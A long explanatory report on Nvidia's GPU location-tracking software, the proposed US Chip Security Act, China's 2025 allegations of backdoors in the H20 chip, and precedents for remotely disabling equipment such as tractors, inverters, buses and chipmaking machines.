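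Nvidia made the service, by then called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in 2026. According to Nvidia's technical post, the customer installs a small program, called an agent, on the computers that contain the GPUs. The agent collects data on power, temperature, workload, errors and the links between chips, and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. The customer can view the whole fleet on a dashboard and download reports.

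Fleet Intelligence can also check a chip's identity and firmware by attestation. The GPU signs measurements of its current state, and Nvidia's attestation service compares them with the expected values for genuine, unaltered firmware. The checks run daily or whenever the customer asks, but they work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but it can't confirm their identity this way. Many chips already abroad therefore get a weaker check, even though the H100 contains a private key that could support a stronger one.

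The technical post doesn't explain how the service works out a location, so outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia calculates a firm limit on distance, as in the ping-based check, or estimates the location from normal network delays. An estimate would be much easier for a smuggler to fool.

The data is intended mainly for the customer, but Nvidia hosts it and also collects anonymous fault information from all users. BIS would presumably see whatever customers produce for its audits. Nvidia has not described giving the bureau direct access to the data.

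Nvidia's documents describe the agent as read-only, meaning it can report on a GPU but cannot change the GPU's settings or operation. Nvidia told Reuters, in a statement quoted by Wccftech, that no feature in its GPUs would let the company or "a remote actor" disable them. According to TechSpot, Nvidia could see that a chip was in a forbidden region but would have no technical way to deactivate it.

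Outsiders can check part of this claim because Nvidia has published the agent's source code. If the agent contained a command to stop a GPU, a competent programmer could find it. But the code doesn't show what is in the chip's firmware, so customers still have to take Nvidia's word that the firmware contains no kill switch.

### From "potentially infeasible" to compulsory

The chip industry continued to oppose a legal requirement after Nvidia announced its software. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, published on 3 March 2026, Semiconductor Industry Association president John Neuffer rejected "blanket mandates" for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Nvidia is a member of the association.

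The association's description "untested" was reasonable, since nobody had published a test of location checks against people determined to cheat them. "Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend for Nvidia's chips, though the association also represents companies whose chips may have weaker support for attestation. The House committee's version later that month partly addressed the objection to a blanket mandate by letting an exporter rely on audits.

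Bill Foster then told MIT Technology Review, in a story published on 12 November, that Nvidia's reaction in private technical discussions had been "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). He added that the company's representatives "never put anything in writing". Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

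This is one lawmaker's memory of private conversations, and he wants the bill to pass. But it fits the other evidence. Reuters reported in May 2025 that independent experts shared Foster's view that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology, and by November 2026 Nvidia had a product that could indicate which country a chip was in. Foster also said he had never asked why the company wasn't using such tools voluntarily.

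Nvidia was under heavy pressure by then. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the day the story appeared, after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him 11 days later. He has since testified that he did not believe she was a spy and that he never gave her confidential information.

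On 30 November, the day before House lawmakers questioned Huang in private, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", which are companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Nvidia now described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's view that the wider package was a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

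The new rule would cover a company like Megaspeed but not a foreign manufacturer or university that bought servers for its own use, so a smuggler might pose as one. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time of the announcement, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported. Nvidia announced no deadline for customers to install it and no penalty for refusing.

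A compulsory tool is still more useful than an optional one, because once a neocloud has to enrol its chips, Nvidia can compare the number enrolled with the number sold and ask about any difference. When customers could decline the tool, an unenrolled chip might only have meant that its owner preferred other software.

Three days later, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. According to Hendrix's transcript, the chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether American companies could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He also said he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone, and that industry and government had to work together.

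In May 2025 Huang had been much more confident. He said that a Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons and wouldn't fit in a backpack, as Fortune reported, and that customers monitored themselves very carefully.

Fleet Intelligence can only read data, so "prevent" overstates what it can do. It might discourage a smuggler who expects somebody to notice, and Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a customer whose machines disappeared. But the software can't shut down a chip that has already reached China.

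### Do the two positions contradict each other?

Nvidia's 2025 and 2026 positions are compatible on the main point, because Reber's post rejects disabling chips and Fleet Intelligence locates them.

| Question | August 2025 | December 2025 | November–December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider disable a chip? | Nvidia says no, and that none should | Nvidia says no | Nvidia has announced no change |
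| Does Nvidia offer a way to locate chips? | Not discussed in Reber's post | Yes, as optional software | Yes, and some foreign customers must use it |
| What is the software for? | – | Energy use, reliability and fleet management | Also BIS audits and detecting smuggling |

The change is harder to reconcile with what Reber wrote about consent. He defended phone-finding features because they were optional and the user controlled them, and he praised monitoring software that worked with the customer's "knowledge and consent". A neocloud in Malaysia will know about Fleet Intelligence and can formally agree to it, but it can no longer decline it and remain a customer in good standing. The tool isn't a backdoor, since Nvidia has disclosed it, but it is no longer comparable to a tracking feature that phone owners can choose to turn on.

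Nvidia's product conflicts more sharply with its trade association's claim that tracking might be infeasible. Nvidia could still argue, with some truth, that a tool for its own customers is easier to build than one that satisfies a law, because the latter would have to work for several manufacturers and survive attempts to cheat. But the basic idea of remotely checking which country a chip is in was no longer speculative by the time Nvidia made its software compulsory.

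Nvidia also controls the measures it has accepted so far. It decides which customers must run Fleet Intelligence, what the agent collects and when to change it. Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce would make many of those decisions. Huang's written testimony doesn't mention the bill or kill switches, so it doesn't show whether Nvidia would accept that loss of control.

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, which may test Nvidia's original objection to kill switches further. Under the bill, advanced GPUs would need a valid licence to operate, and somebody would have to verify it before a chip could connect. Nvidia could not comply by adding another report to Fleet Intelligence, because a chip without a licence would have to be refused a connection.

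## What did China's regulator allege about the H20, and what followed?

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over suspected backdoors in the H20. It suggested that outsiders could track Nvidia's chips and shut them down, but it published no proof that anyone could do either to an H20. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. They have since let in only a small share of the stronger H200s that the US government was willing to let Nvidia sell.

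### A chip made for one country

Nvidia developed the H20, a less powerful chip for Chinese customers, in late 2023 after the US tightened its export rules. 德正 (2025), writing for the German broadcaster DW, put its performance at 15 to 30 per cent of the H100's, but it brought in 80 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in China. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Nvidia then ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, because of strong Chinese demand, according to a Reuters report cited in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025). In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

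Many people in China were suspicious of the H20's return. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) traces much of this suspicion to remarks by two members of Trump's cabinet, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, who had publicly called the H20 outdated and said that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. China's commerce ministry denied having asked for the sales to resume. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat that some foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips.

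### What the regulator wrote

The CAC's statement is only a few sentences long. In Geopolitechs' full translation, the regulator wrote that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. It added that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The CAC didn't name the lawmakers or experts, or describe the security problems. China Daily (2025) carried a softer English version from the state news agency Xinhua, in which the security risks were only "alleged".

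The regulator's claim about lawmakers was true, because the Chip Security Act had been before Congress since May. Its claim about experts probably goes back to a Reuters report from that month, which cited independent experts on tracking in its coverage of Bill Foster's plans. "Mature" fairly described location checks but overstated the readiness of remote shutdown, which nobody had documented in an Nvidia product.

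Only the last sentence concerned the H20 itself. In it, the CAC told Nvidia to explain the "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s it sold in China, and to submit supporting materials. The CAC assumed there was a risk but didn't claim that anyone had found a backdoor. It also didn't say what kind of material would be sufficient.

The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Each lets officials summon a company when they find a significant risk, and the third also lets them order an outside audit. The relevant articles don't quite fit this case, because they concern companies that run networks or process data, and Nvidia was selling hardware. They would fit much better if the H20 were secretly sending data back to Nvidia.

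A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs puts the maximum fine that could follow at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a company. The greater threat to Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review, though it was not under one at the time of the summons. The CAC opened such a review of the US memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023 and failed the company less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and private companies with no such obligation became wary of buying them.

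### The case for a backdoor

The CAC released no technical evidence with its statement, such as firmware containing a stop command or a recording of an H20 sending out its location. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It published its blog post against kill switches five days later. In late August, Jensen Huang said that China had asked about backdoors and that Nvidia had made it very clear there were none in the H20. Neither side appears to have published any documents Nvidia gave the regulator.

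State-linked media kept criticizing the H20 in August. The best-known attack was a commentary titled "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?", which news outlets around the world attributed to *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reports its demand that Nvidia produce "convincing security proofs". But the commentary never appeared in the newspaper, according to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media. Meng Fanzhe, an editor on the paper's commentary page, posted it to a WeChat account with a chatty video. The project's director, David Bandurski, called it an "attack-dog tactic". A WeChat post commits the party leadership to much less than a printed commentary, which can signal the leadership's views.

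The most detailed argument came on 10 August from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Yuyuan Tantian's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) describes three ways to build a shutdown function:

- a circuit in the chip's power management that cuts the power when some condition is met;
- firmware that checks the chip's location or authorisation when it starts;
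- instructions hidden in updates to CUDA, the software that developers use to program Nvidia's chips.

All three are possible, and the start-up check resembles the lock that Foster had proposed. As the article points out, Nvidia also sold the H20 almost only in China, so an attacker could disable H20s without affecting American customers. But the article doesn't show any of these mechanisms in a real H20. One of its examples is a chip that shuts itself off after 500 hours of use, which a chip running continuously would reach in about three weeks. Chinese companies had been running H20s for over a year.

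Yuyuan Tantian also relied on the 2024 CNAS report that proposed a security module for AI chips. CNAS found that leading chips already had many of the functions such a module would need, but those functions, such as signed firmware, are not an off switch. The article also described the bill that Foster backed as requiring backdoors, but the bill required location verification and a study of other methods.

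The argument about updates is much stronger than the one about hidden circuits. Nvidia designed the H20 more than a year before Foster's proposal, so the chip's circuits could hardly have been a response to it. But Nvidia could respond through an update, and customers need new drivers and CUDA versions to keep using the latest software. Even if Nvidia is honest in saying the H20 has no kill switch, buyers can't know from that what a later update will contain, especially if Congress changes the law first.

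In *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* (马 and 武, 2025), an article for the state-run *Global Times*, the security researcher Liu Xinran explained that Nvidia keeps most of the design secret and doesn't publish the source code of its key drivers and firmware, so independent verification would be difficult in the short term. That made it hard for Chinese engineers to prove that a backdoor existed, or for Nvidia to prove that it didn't.

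The precedents in the same article are weaker. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360, suggested that a driver could use Wi-Fi information to locate a chip, but data-centre servers normally use cables. The security company Qi An Xin pointed to the Management Engine, a small controller inside Intel's processors. In 2017 researchers at a Russian security firm found a hidden setting that turns it off, and Qi An Xin suspects that the US National Security Agency asked for it. The setting shows that a chipmaker may leave undocumented functions in its products, but it doesn't give an outsider remote control of the computer. If anything, disabling the controller removes a possible route for attackers.

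Nvidia also had a strong commercial reason not to hide a kill switch in the H20, since its discovery would have badly damaged the company's business far beyond China. The public evidence supports the claim that someone could build a backdoor into such a chip, but it gives no good reason to think Nvidia did.

### Trackers in the boxes

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had been secretly putting location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. The trackers were separate devices, unconnected to the chips' own functions. Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities used them only on shipments under investigation, according to *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (The Nation Thailand, 2025), which carried the Reuters report. Five people in the server trade also knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro.

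The trackers were usually in the packaging. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Resellers had found some of them, according to a source who had seen pictures and videos of people taking them out. BIS was typically involved, and the FBI and Homeland Security investigators sometimes took part.

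Nvidia told Reuters that it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products, and Dell said it knew of no such government programme. Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, thought it as likely as not that the manufacturers didn't know about the trackers. US agencies had used similar trackers on aircraft parts and other controlled goods for decades.

The report gave Chinese buyers good reason to distrust the US government, which had shown that it would track hardware without telling the buyer. But the report isn't evidence about the H20. A tracker in a box can't disable a chip, and it is useless once somebody throws it away. The authorities were also looking for illegal shipments, while Nvidia sold the H20 to China legally. If anything, the trackers are mild evidence against a secret location feature, because investigators who could locate the chips remotely would have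 had less need to hide phone-sized devices in the packaging.

### What Beijing let companies buy

In the weeks around the summons, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the guidance was strongest for government and national security work, including work by private companies. CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported that officials had also called in ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu to explain why they relied on the chip.

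Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to April 2025, the last before the US ban took full effect. In the quarter to October 2025, when Washington was allowing sales again, it reported only about $50 million. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had also told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China.

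When Trump decided that December to allow sales of the H200, it was again up to Beijing whether Chinese companies could buy the chips. Washington eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, but Chinese officials held back for months. In July 2026 they told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to state how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000. In *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), analysts said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

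ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their US licences were thought to allow up to 100,000 each, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, which fits Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 on the mainland.

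AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, including the H200, to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

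Kress also put licensed Hopper sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter to 25 October. That is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips, because it would mean a price of $4,000 per chip, and an H200 costs several times that. Either most of the stored chips weren't part of that quarter's sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

Chinese chipmakers have gained from Nvidia's absence. By July 2026, Chinese companies were moving more of their AI chip spending to domestic suppliers, according to Li's *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (2026). The Emerging Technology Observatory's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025) notes that the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon reported a revenue increase of more than 4,000 per cent in August 2025, but those results covered the first half of the year, so the summons can't have caused the increase. The US ban on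 the H20 in April is a more plausible cause of some of it.

Beijing's response to the Chip Security Act had changed by July 2026, when senators prepared to add it to the NDAA with two other chip bills. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, objected to "negative content about China" in the legislation and warned of damage to global supply chains. In the remarks that Chow quoted, Liu didn't mention backdoors, tracking or remote shutdown. That may be only because the bill was grouped with the other two, which would directly restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment.

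### Security worry or bargaining move?

The CAC had good reason to ask questions in July 2025, because Foster's start-up lock, or the study in the original Chip Security Act, could have led to a mechanism that also worked on lawful chips such as the H20. This reading explains why the regulator cited US lawmakers and why the guidance was strictest for government and security work. ThePrint's *China doesn't trust Nvidia chips* describes Chinese analysts who saw a double standard, complaining that the US had undermined Huawei on security grounds while exporting hardware that could spy on its buyers.

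China's treatment of the H200 is harder to reconcile with the view that security concerns drove its response to the H20. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H20, and Nvidia controls its firmware too. If the CAC had found a remote off switch in the H20, letting China's biggest internet companies install tens of thousands of H200s a year later would have been reckless. Nvidia's answers may have reassured the CAC, but the regulator never announced this.

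The other explanation is that Beijing used the summons to gain leverage over Washington and help Chinese chipmakers. Chen (2025) notes in *For Nvidia* that the summons came days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington had lifted its ban. DW reports that China's market regulator was already investigating Nvidia for suspected antitrust violations. The Micron case had shown that a security review could get Washington's attention, since the Senate majority leader and the US commerce secretary both raised it with the Chinese government.

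State media gave this reading some support. China Daily's editorial *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025) presented the return of the H20 as an attempt to stop Huawei's Ascend chips. Yuyuan Tantian complained that the H20 was outdated and used too much electricity, which has nothing to do with backdoors. Industrial policy also explains why officials discouraged a weak chip that domestic products could replace, and later rationed a stronger one that was harder to match. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that Washington's hope of keeping China dependent on American technology was never compatible with Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

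The bargaining explanation is hard to test, however, because it fits almost any decision. It would have fitted a ban as well as the limited reopening that happened. Security concerns and industrial policy probably worked together. Security best explains the questions about the H20 and the limits on government use, while industrial policy better explains why so few H200s entered China.

### The price of a proposal

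When the CAC summoned Nvidia, no US law required a tracking or shutdown feature, and the Chip Security Act had not yet had a committee vote. The bill was already hurting Nvidia in China, because the regulator could quote American politicians instead of producing its own evidence. CGTN used the bill in the same way in August, when it warned that compulsory tracking could give attackers a way in.

It is impossible to say how much of the lost business the proposal caused, because it was only one of several possible causes. H20 sales fell by about 99 per cent between the quarter to April and the quarter to October 2025. In the same months Washington banned the chip, brought it back and claimed a share of the revenue, which *China's Nvidia pushback is only just beginning*, a Reuters commentary in The Daily Star, predicted would annoy Beijing further. Nvidia's order for 300,000 chips shows that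 it still expected strong demand in July, two months after the bill became public, so the bill alone had evidently not put customers off. Sales fell after Chinese officials took up the issue and told companies to avoid the chip.

Later drafts of the bill include a sentence about kill switches, but it would do little to reassure a Chinese buyer. The sentence doesn't forbid a kill switch, and a data centre bought today will depend on Nvidia's updates for years.

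## What happened when other equipment could be disabled from afar?

Companies have remotely disabled equipment that was already in other people's hands. In 2022 a Ukrainian dealer reportedly locked farm machines that Russian troops had stolen, and in 2024 some solar inverters in the United States stopped working after failing a check that their manufacturer had built in. There is evidence that electric buses in Norway and chipmaking machines in Taiwan could be disabled remotely, but nobody is known to have done it. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email after the US government sanctioned him, though nobody interfered with his devices. There is no public record of anyone remotely shutting down an AI chip, so these are some of the closest precedents.

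### Machines that stopped working

Russian troops captured the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in March 2022 and emptied a John Deere dealership called Agrotek, taking 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters that cost $300,000 each. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that the thieves shipped the machinery more than 700 miles to Chechnya but couldn't use any of it because someone had locked it remotely.

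The machines also carried GPS, which showed their route as far as the Chechen village of Zakhan Yurt. The tracking did not lead to their return, but a separate feature, the lock, made them useless to the thieves.

Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, says the dealer locked the machines. The dealer was protecting its own stock, and there is no sign that a government ordered it to act. But the story depends on one unnamed Ukrainian businessman who spoke to CNN, as DW noted when it repeated the report. Accounts also differ on how many machines the dealer locked. According to Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, the dealer locked only "some of the equipment". The locks may not have held for long, since Modern Farmer's *Russian Troops Reportedly Loot $5 Million of Farm Equipment* (2022) reports that Eastern Europe has hackers who can get some use out of locked machines.

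The solar inverter case is better documented, though the companies involved disagree about the cause. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current used in a house. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in American homes and displayed a message to contact the dealer.

According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye said its contracts forbid distributors to sell inverters in the United States without certification from UL, an American safety-testing organisation. It said the inverters regularly check whether they are authorised and automatically display the message if the check fails. Deye said only "a few" inverters had shown the message, all in the United States, and denied controlling them remotely.

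Sol-Ark, an American company that sells inverters containing Deye's hardware and software, said the affected inverters were Deye-branded products sold without authorisation. It said it had no control over Deye's actions but offered the owners replacements at a reduced price. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, noted that some of the messages mentioned exclusivity agreements. This suggests that the check protected a sales territory as well as safety, though EG4 had an interest in criticising its rivals.

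Deye may be right that nobody sent a shutdown command. An automatic check is a preset refusal, like a geofence, and needs no order at the time. But the inverters had worked until that month, so something must have changed, perhaps a date in the firmware or a server's response. Deye wrote the check and decided what would make it fail. BornCity's blog post *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports that only inverters without an internet connection would keep working. If so, the check depended on Deye's servers. The post's title also names two countries that Deye said were unaffected.

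Of the five cases, this one most resembles the diversion of AI chips. The inverters had reached a market where their manufacturer did not allow them, and disabling them hurt the households that had bought them, not whoever had broken the distribution contract. A geofenced chip could likewise stop working for a buyer who didn't know it had been diverted.

### Machines that could be stopped

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding county, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where they were isolated from outside networks. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that only the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air. Yutong also had access to the bus's battery and power supply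 control system through a Romanian SIM card, so "in theory" it could stop the bus or make it unusable.

EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) points out that Ruter found a connection through which someone might turn the buses off remotely, but did not report an actual shutdown. Some reports went further than Ruter, including an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025), which said the test showed that the manufacturer could do this.

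Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said that over-the-air updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. Ruter's account of the connection deserves more weight than the manufacturer's denial because Ruter examined a bus, but it is still an inference that someone with access could shut the bus down. Yutong's approval rule limits what the company does with the connection, but the connection might allow more.

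Other buyers have mostly relied on documents and assurances. In September 2026, the Danish transport agency Movia released an assessment in which the consultancy EY found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater risk, but EY used questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus. Siow told Singapore's parliament that manufacturers had given assurances that their buses had no remote-control capability, and that officials were doing more checks (*Independent Testing to Verify Cybersecurity Capabilities of Electric Public Bus Manufacturer*, 2026). The British government considers the risk managed. About 600 of England's 30,000 buses are Yutongs, and workshops install their updates on site, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026).

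Ruter could easily isolate the bus because only one connection linked its critical systems to the outside world. It began developing firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals so that its staff could inspect an update before it reached the bus. According to Bus-News, somebody can also remove the SIM card in an emergency. Separately, experts found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and the platform's provider fixed them.

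There is less evidence about chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and TSMC uses them in Taiwan to manufacture chips for Nvidia and others. According to Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024), both companies have ways to disable these machines during an invasion. US officials had privately raised the danger with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. When Dutch officials met ASML to discuss it, the company reassured them that it could disable the machines remotely.

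All of this comes from anonymous sources. Bangkok Post attributes the American concerns to two people and ASML's reassurance to two others, which is better than relying on a single source, but outsiders still can't verify the claims. Nobody has reported a test of the shutdown, how it would work, or which company or government would order it. The sources may also have had a reason to make the shutdown sound reliable, because China has less to gain from seizing factories if it expects their machines to be disabled.

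TSMC, as the owner, would probably want this shutdown. It reportedly has its own ways of disabling the machines, and both companies would be acting against an invader who had seized them. An off switch in an exported AI chip, by contrast, could be used against the lawful owner.

### An account instead of a device

President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, in February 2025. In *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025), an Associated Press report from that May, court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. His British bank accounts were also blocked. Microsoft didn't respond to the Associated Press's request for comment.

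Two weeks later, Microsoft (2025) said in a statement to Danish media that it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services". It said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated this to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

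The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because Microsoft could have kept serving the court while one person lost his account, but they differ on who decided to cut him off. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, gave the company's fullest answer to British MPs in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said that the ICC had decided to cut Khan off in response to the sanction, and that the court could switch its own users on and off, just as Parliament can. The MPs were not convinced, and Martin Wrigley argued that Microsoft had to follow the sanction and that Khan was cut off as a result. Milward replied "We did" before returning to the court's control over its own accounts, so it is unclear what he was conceding.

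Nobody disputes that Khan lost his account after the sanction, or that Microsoft took part in the discussions beforehand. Milward said those discussions also involved the US government. Even if a court administrator closed the account, American pressure had still affected an official in The Hague through an American supplier.

A later case shows that Microsoft can withdraw services deliberately and selectively. In September 2025, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense after a review of allegations in *The Guardian*. He presented this as Microsoft's own choice and wrote that the company was "not a government or a country". Milward gave MPs the commercial argument against doing this often, saying that a company that willingly cut off its customers wouldn't stay in business for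 long.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who held the control | Who decided to use it | Actual use or capability? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Deere machines, 2022 | Reportedly the dealer | Reportedly the dealer | Use | One unnamed businessman, through CNN |
| Deye inverters, 2024 | Deye | Deye, through a rule set in advance | Use | Deye confirms the check and the message; scale and motive disputed |
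| Yutong buses, 2025 | Yutong, according to Ruter | Nobody | Capability | A test of one bus; Yutong denies it |
| ASML machines, 2024 | ASML and TSMC | Nobody | Capability | Anonymous sources |
| ICC prosecutor's email, 2025 | Microsoft and the court | Disputed, but after a US sanction | Use | Both sides confirm the loss |

Most of these controls had an ordinary purpose. Yutong's connection was for updates and diagnostics, a lock on a tractor helps against theft, and any organisation needs a way to close an email account. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, inverters generally allow remote access for updates and maintenance, and utilities usually install firewalls to stop them communicating directly with China. Deye's authorisation check is the exception, because it was meant to stop people using inverters that Deye had not approved for sale in their country.

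If Ruter is right about Yutong, a supplier in every case kept some control over equipment or accounts that were in other people's hands. The supplier was usually the manufacturer, though in Ukraine it was apparently the dealer, and at the ICC the customer shared control with Microsoft. A government can therefore try to reach the equipment or accounts by pressuring the supplier. Only the ICC case shows a government doing this. The Dutch government asked ASML what the company could do, but is not reported to have ordered anything. Norwegian concern about Yutong is partly about Beijing, but Ruter's published findings contain no evidence that the Chinese government has used the connection or tried to.

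None of the five cases involves a hacker taking over a manufacturer's off switch, the danger David Reber stressed in Nvidia's argument against kill switches. The flaws in the bus-update platform come closest, but there is no report that anyone exploited them. The absence of such a takeover is weak evidence against Reber, because five cases are too few to rule out a rare attack.

The sample is also biased, because these cases are known from news coverage and each suited a story about remote control. The news is much less likely to cover a lock that a thief quietly removed, or the many machines that manufacturers could disable but never have. Three uses in five cases are therefore no basis for estimating how often suppliers use such powers, or how likely a government is to demand that they do. The cases also can't show whether locks deter theft, since that would require comparing thefts of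 equipment with and without them.

### How AI chips differ

Disconnecting equipment from the network seems to defeat several of these controls. A Yutong bus can run without its SIM card, and Deye's offline inverters reportedly kept working. A disable command for AI chips would have the same weakness, since a smuggler could train models on an isolated cluster for months, bringing in data on disks. None of the five cases is known to have involved anything like offline licensing, the design that would be hardest to defeat by disconnecting, so they provide little evidence about it.

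Owners of AI chips are also far better equipped to resist than a household with a disabled inverter, because they employ engineers who can inspect network traffic, hold back updates and study firmware, much as Ruter has begun to do with its buses. They have more money at stake too. The servers that prosecutors say went to China during a few weeks of the Super Micro scheme were worth about a hundred times as much as the machinery stolen from Melitopol. Gamers and miners got around Nvidia's mining cap for much smaller rewards.

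AI chips depend less on their supplier for maintenance than ASML's chipmaking machines do. ASML's machines need regular attention from its engineers, so the company could eventually stop many of them just by withdrawing its staff and spare parts. A data centre can replace failed chips from its own stock and keep the rest running on old software.

However, a partial shutdown does more damage when chips are used in large clusters. If a dealer locks ten of 27 farm machines, the thief still has 17 that work, but losing a few hundred chips can interrupt a training job that runs on thousands. That would hurt a smuggler who had unlocked most of a cluster but not all of it, and it would hurt a lawful owner just as much if some chips failed a check by mistake.

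## Would these features give governments remote control over computing power?

A location check alone would not give governments remote control over computing power, because a chip keeps working after it reports its position. But a law requiring these checks would bring a government closer to being able to stop chips in other countries. The law would mainly change what owners have to install and what officials know.

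Some people who want governments to regulate AI through chips share this worry. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that computing power is a good target for regulation because chips are easy to detect and count, sellers can withhold them, and only a few companies make them. They also listed the centralisation of power among the risks of their approach. Scher and Thiergart note that tracking gets easier when export controls concentrate chips in a few countries, because fewer governments have to cooperate. They add that if strong export controls and cybersecurity preserved the American lead, the US government could control frontier AI through domestic regulation, at least for a while. They offer this as a reason a treaty might be unnecessary, but it would also give one government a lot of power.

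The argument that location checks lead to remote control has four premises:

1. A mandate sets up a channel through which chips report, and a register of who has them.
2. The keys and firmware behind the check could also make a chip refuse to run or shut down.
3. Congress or the Commerce Department can later widen a law written against smuggling.
4. A government that can give orders to the manufacturer then controls the chips.

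### A channel and a register

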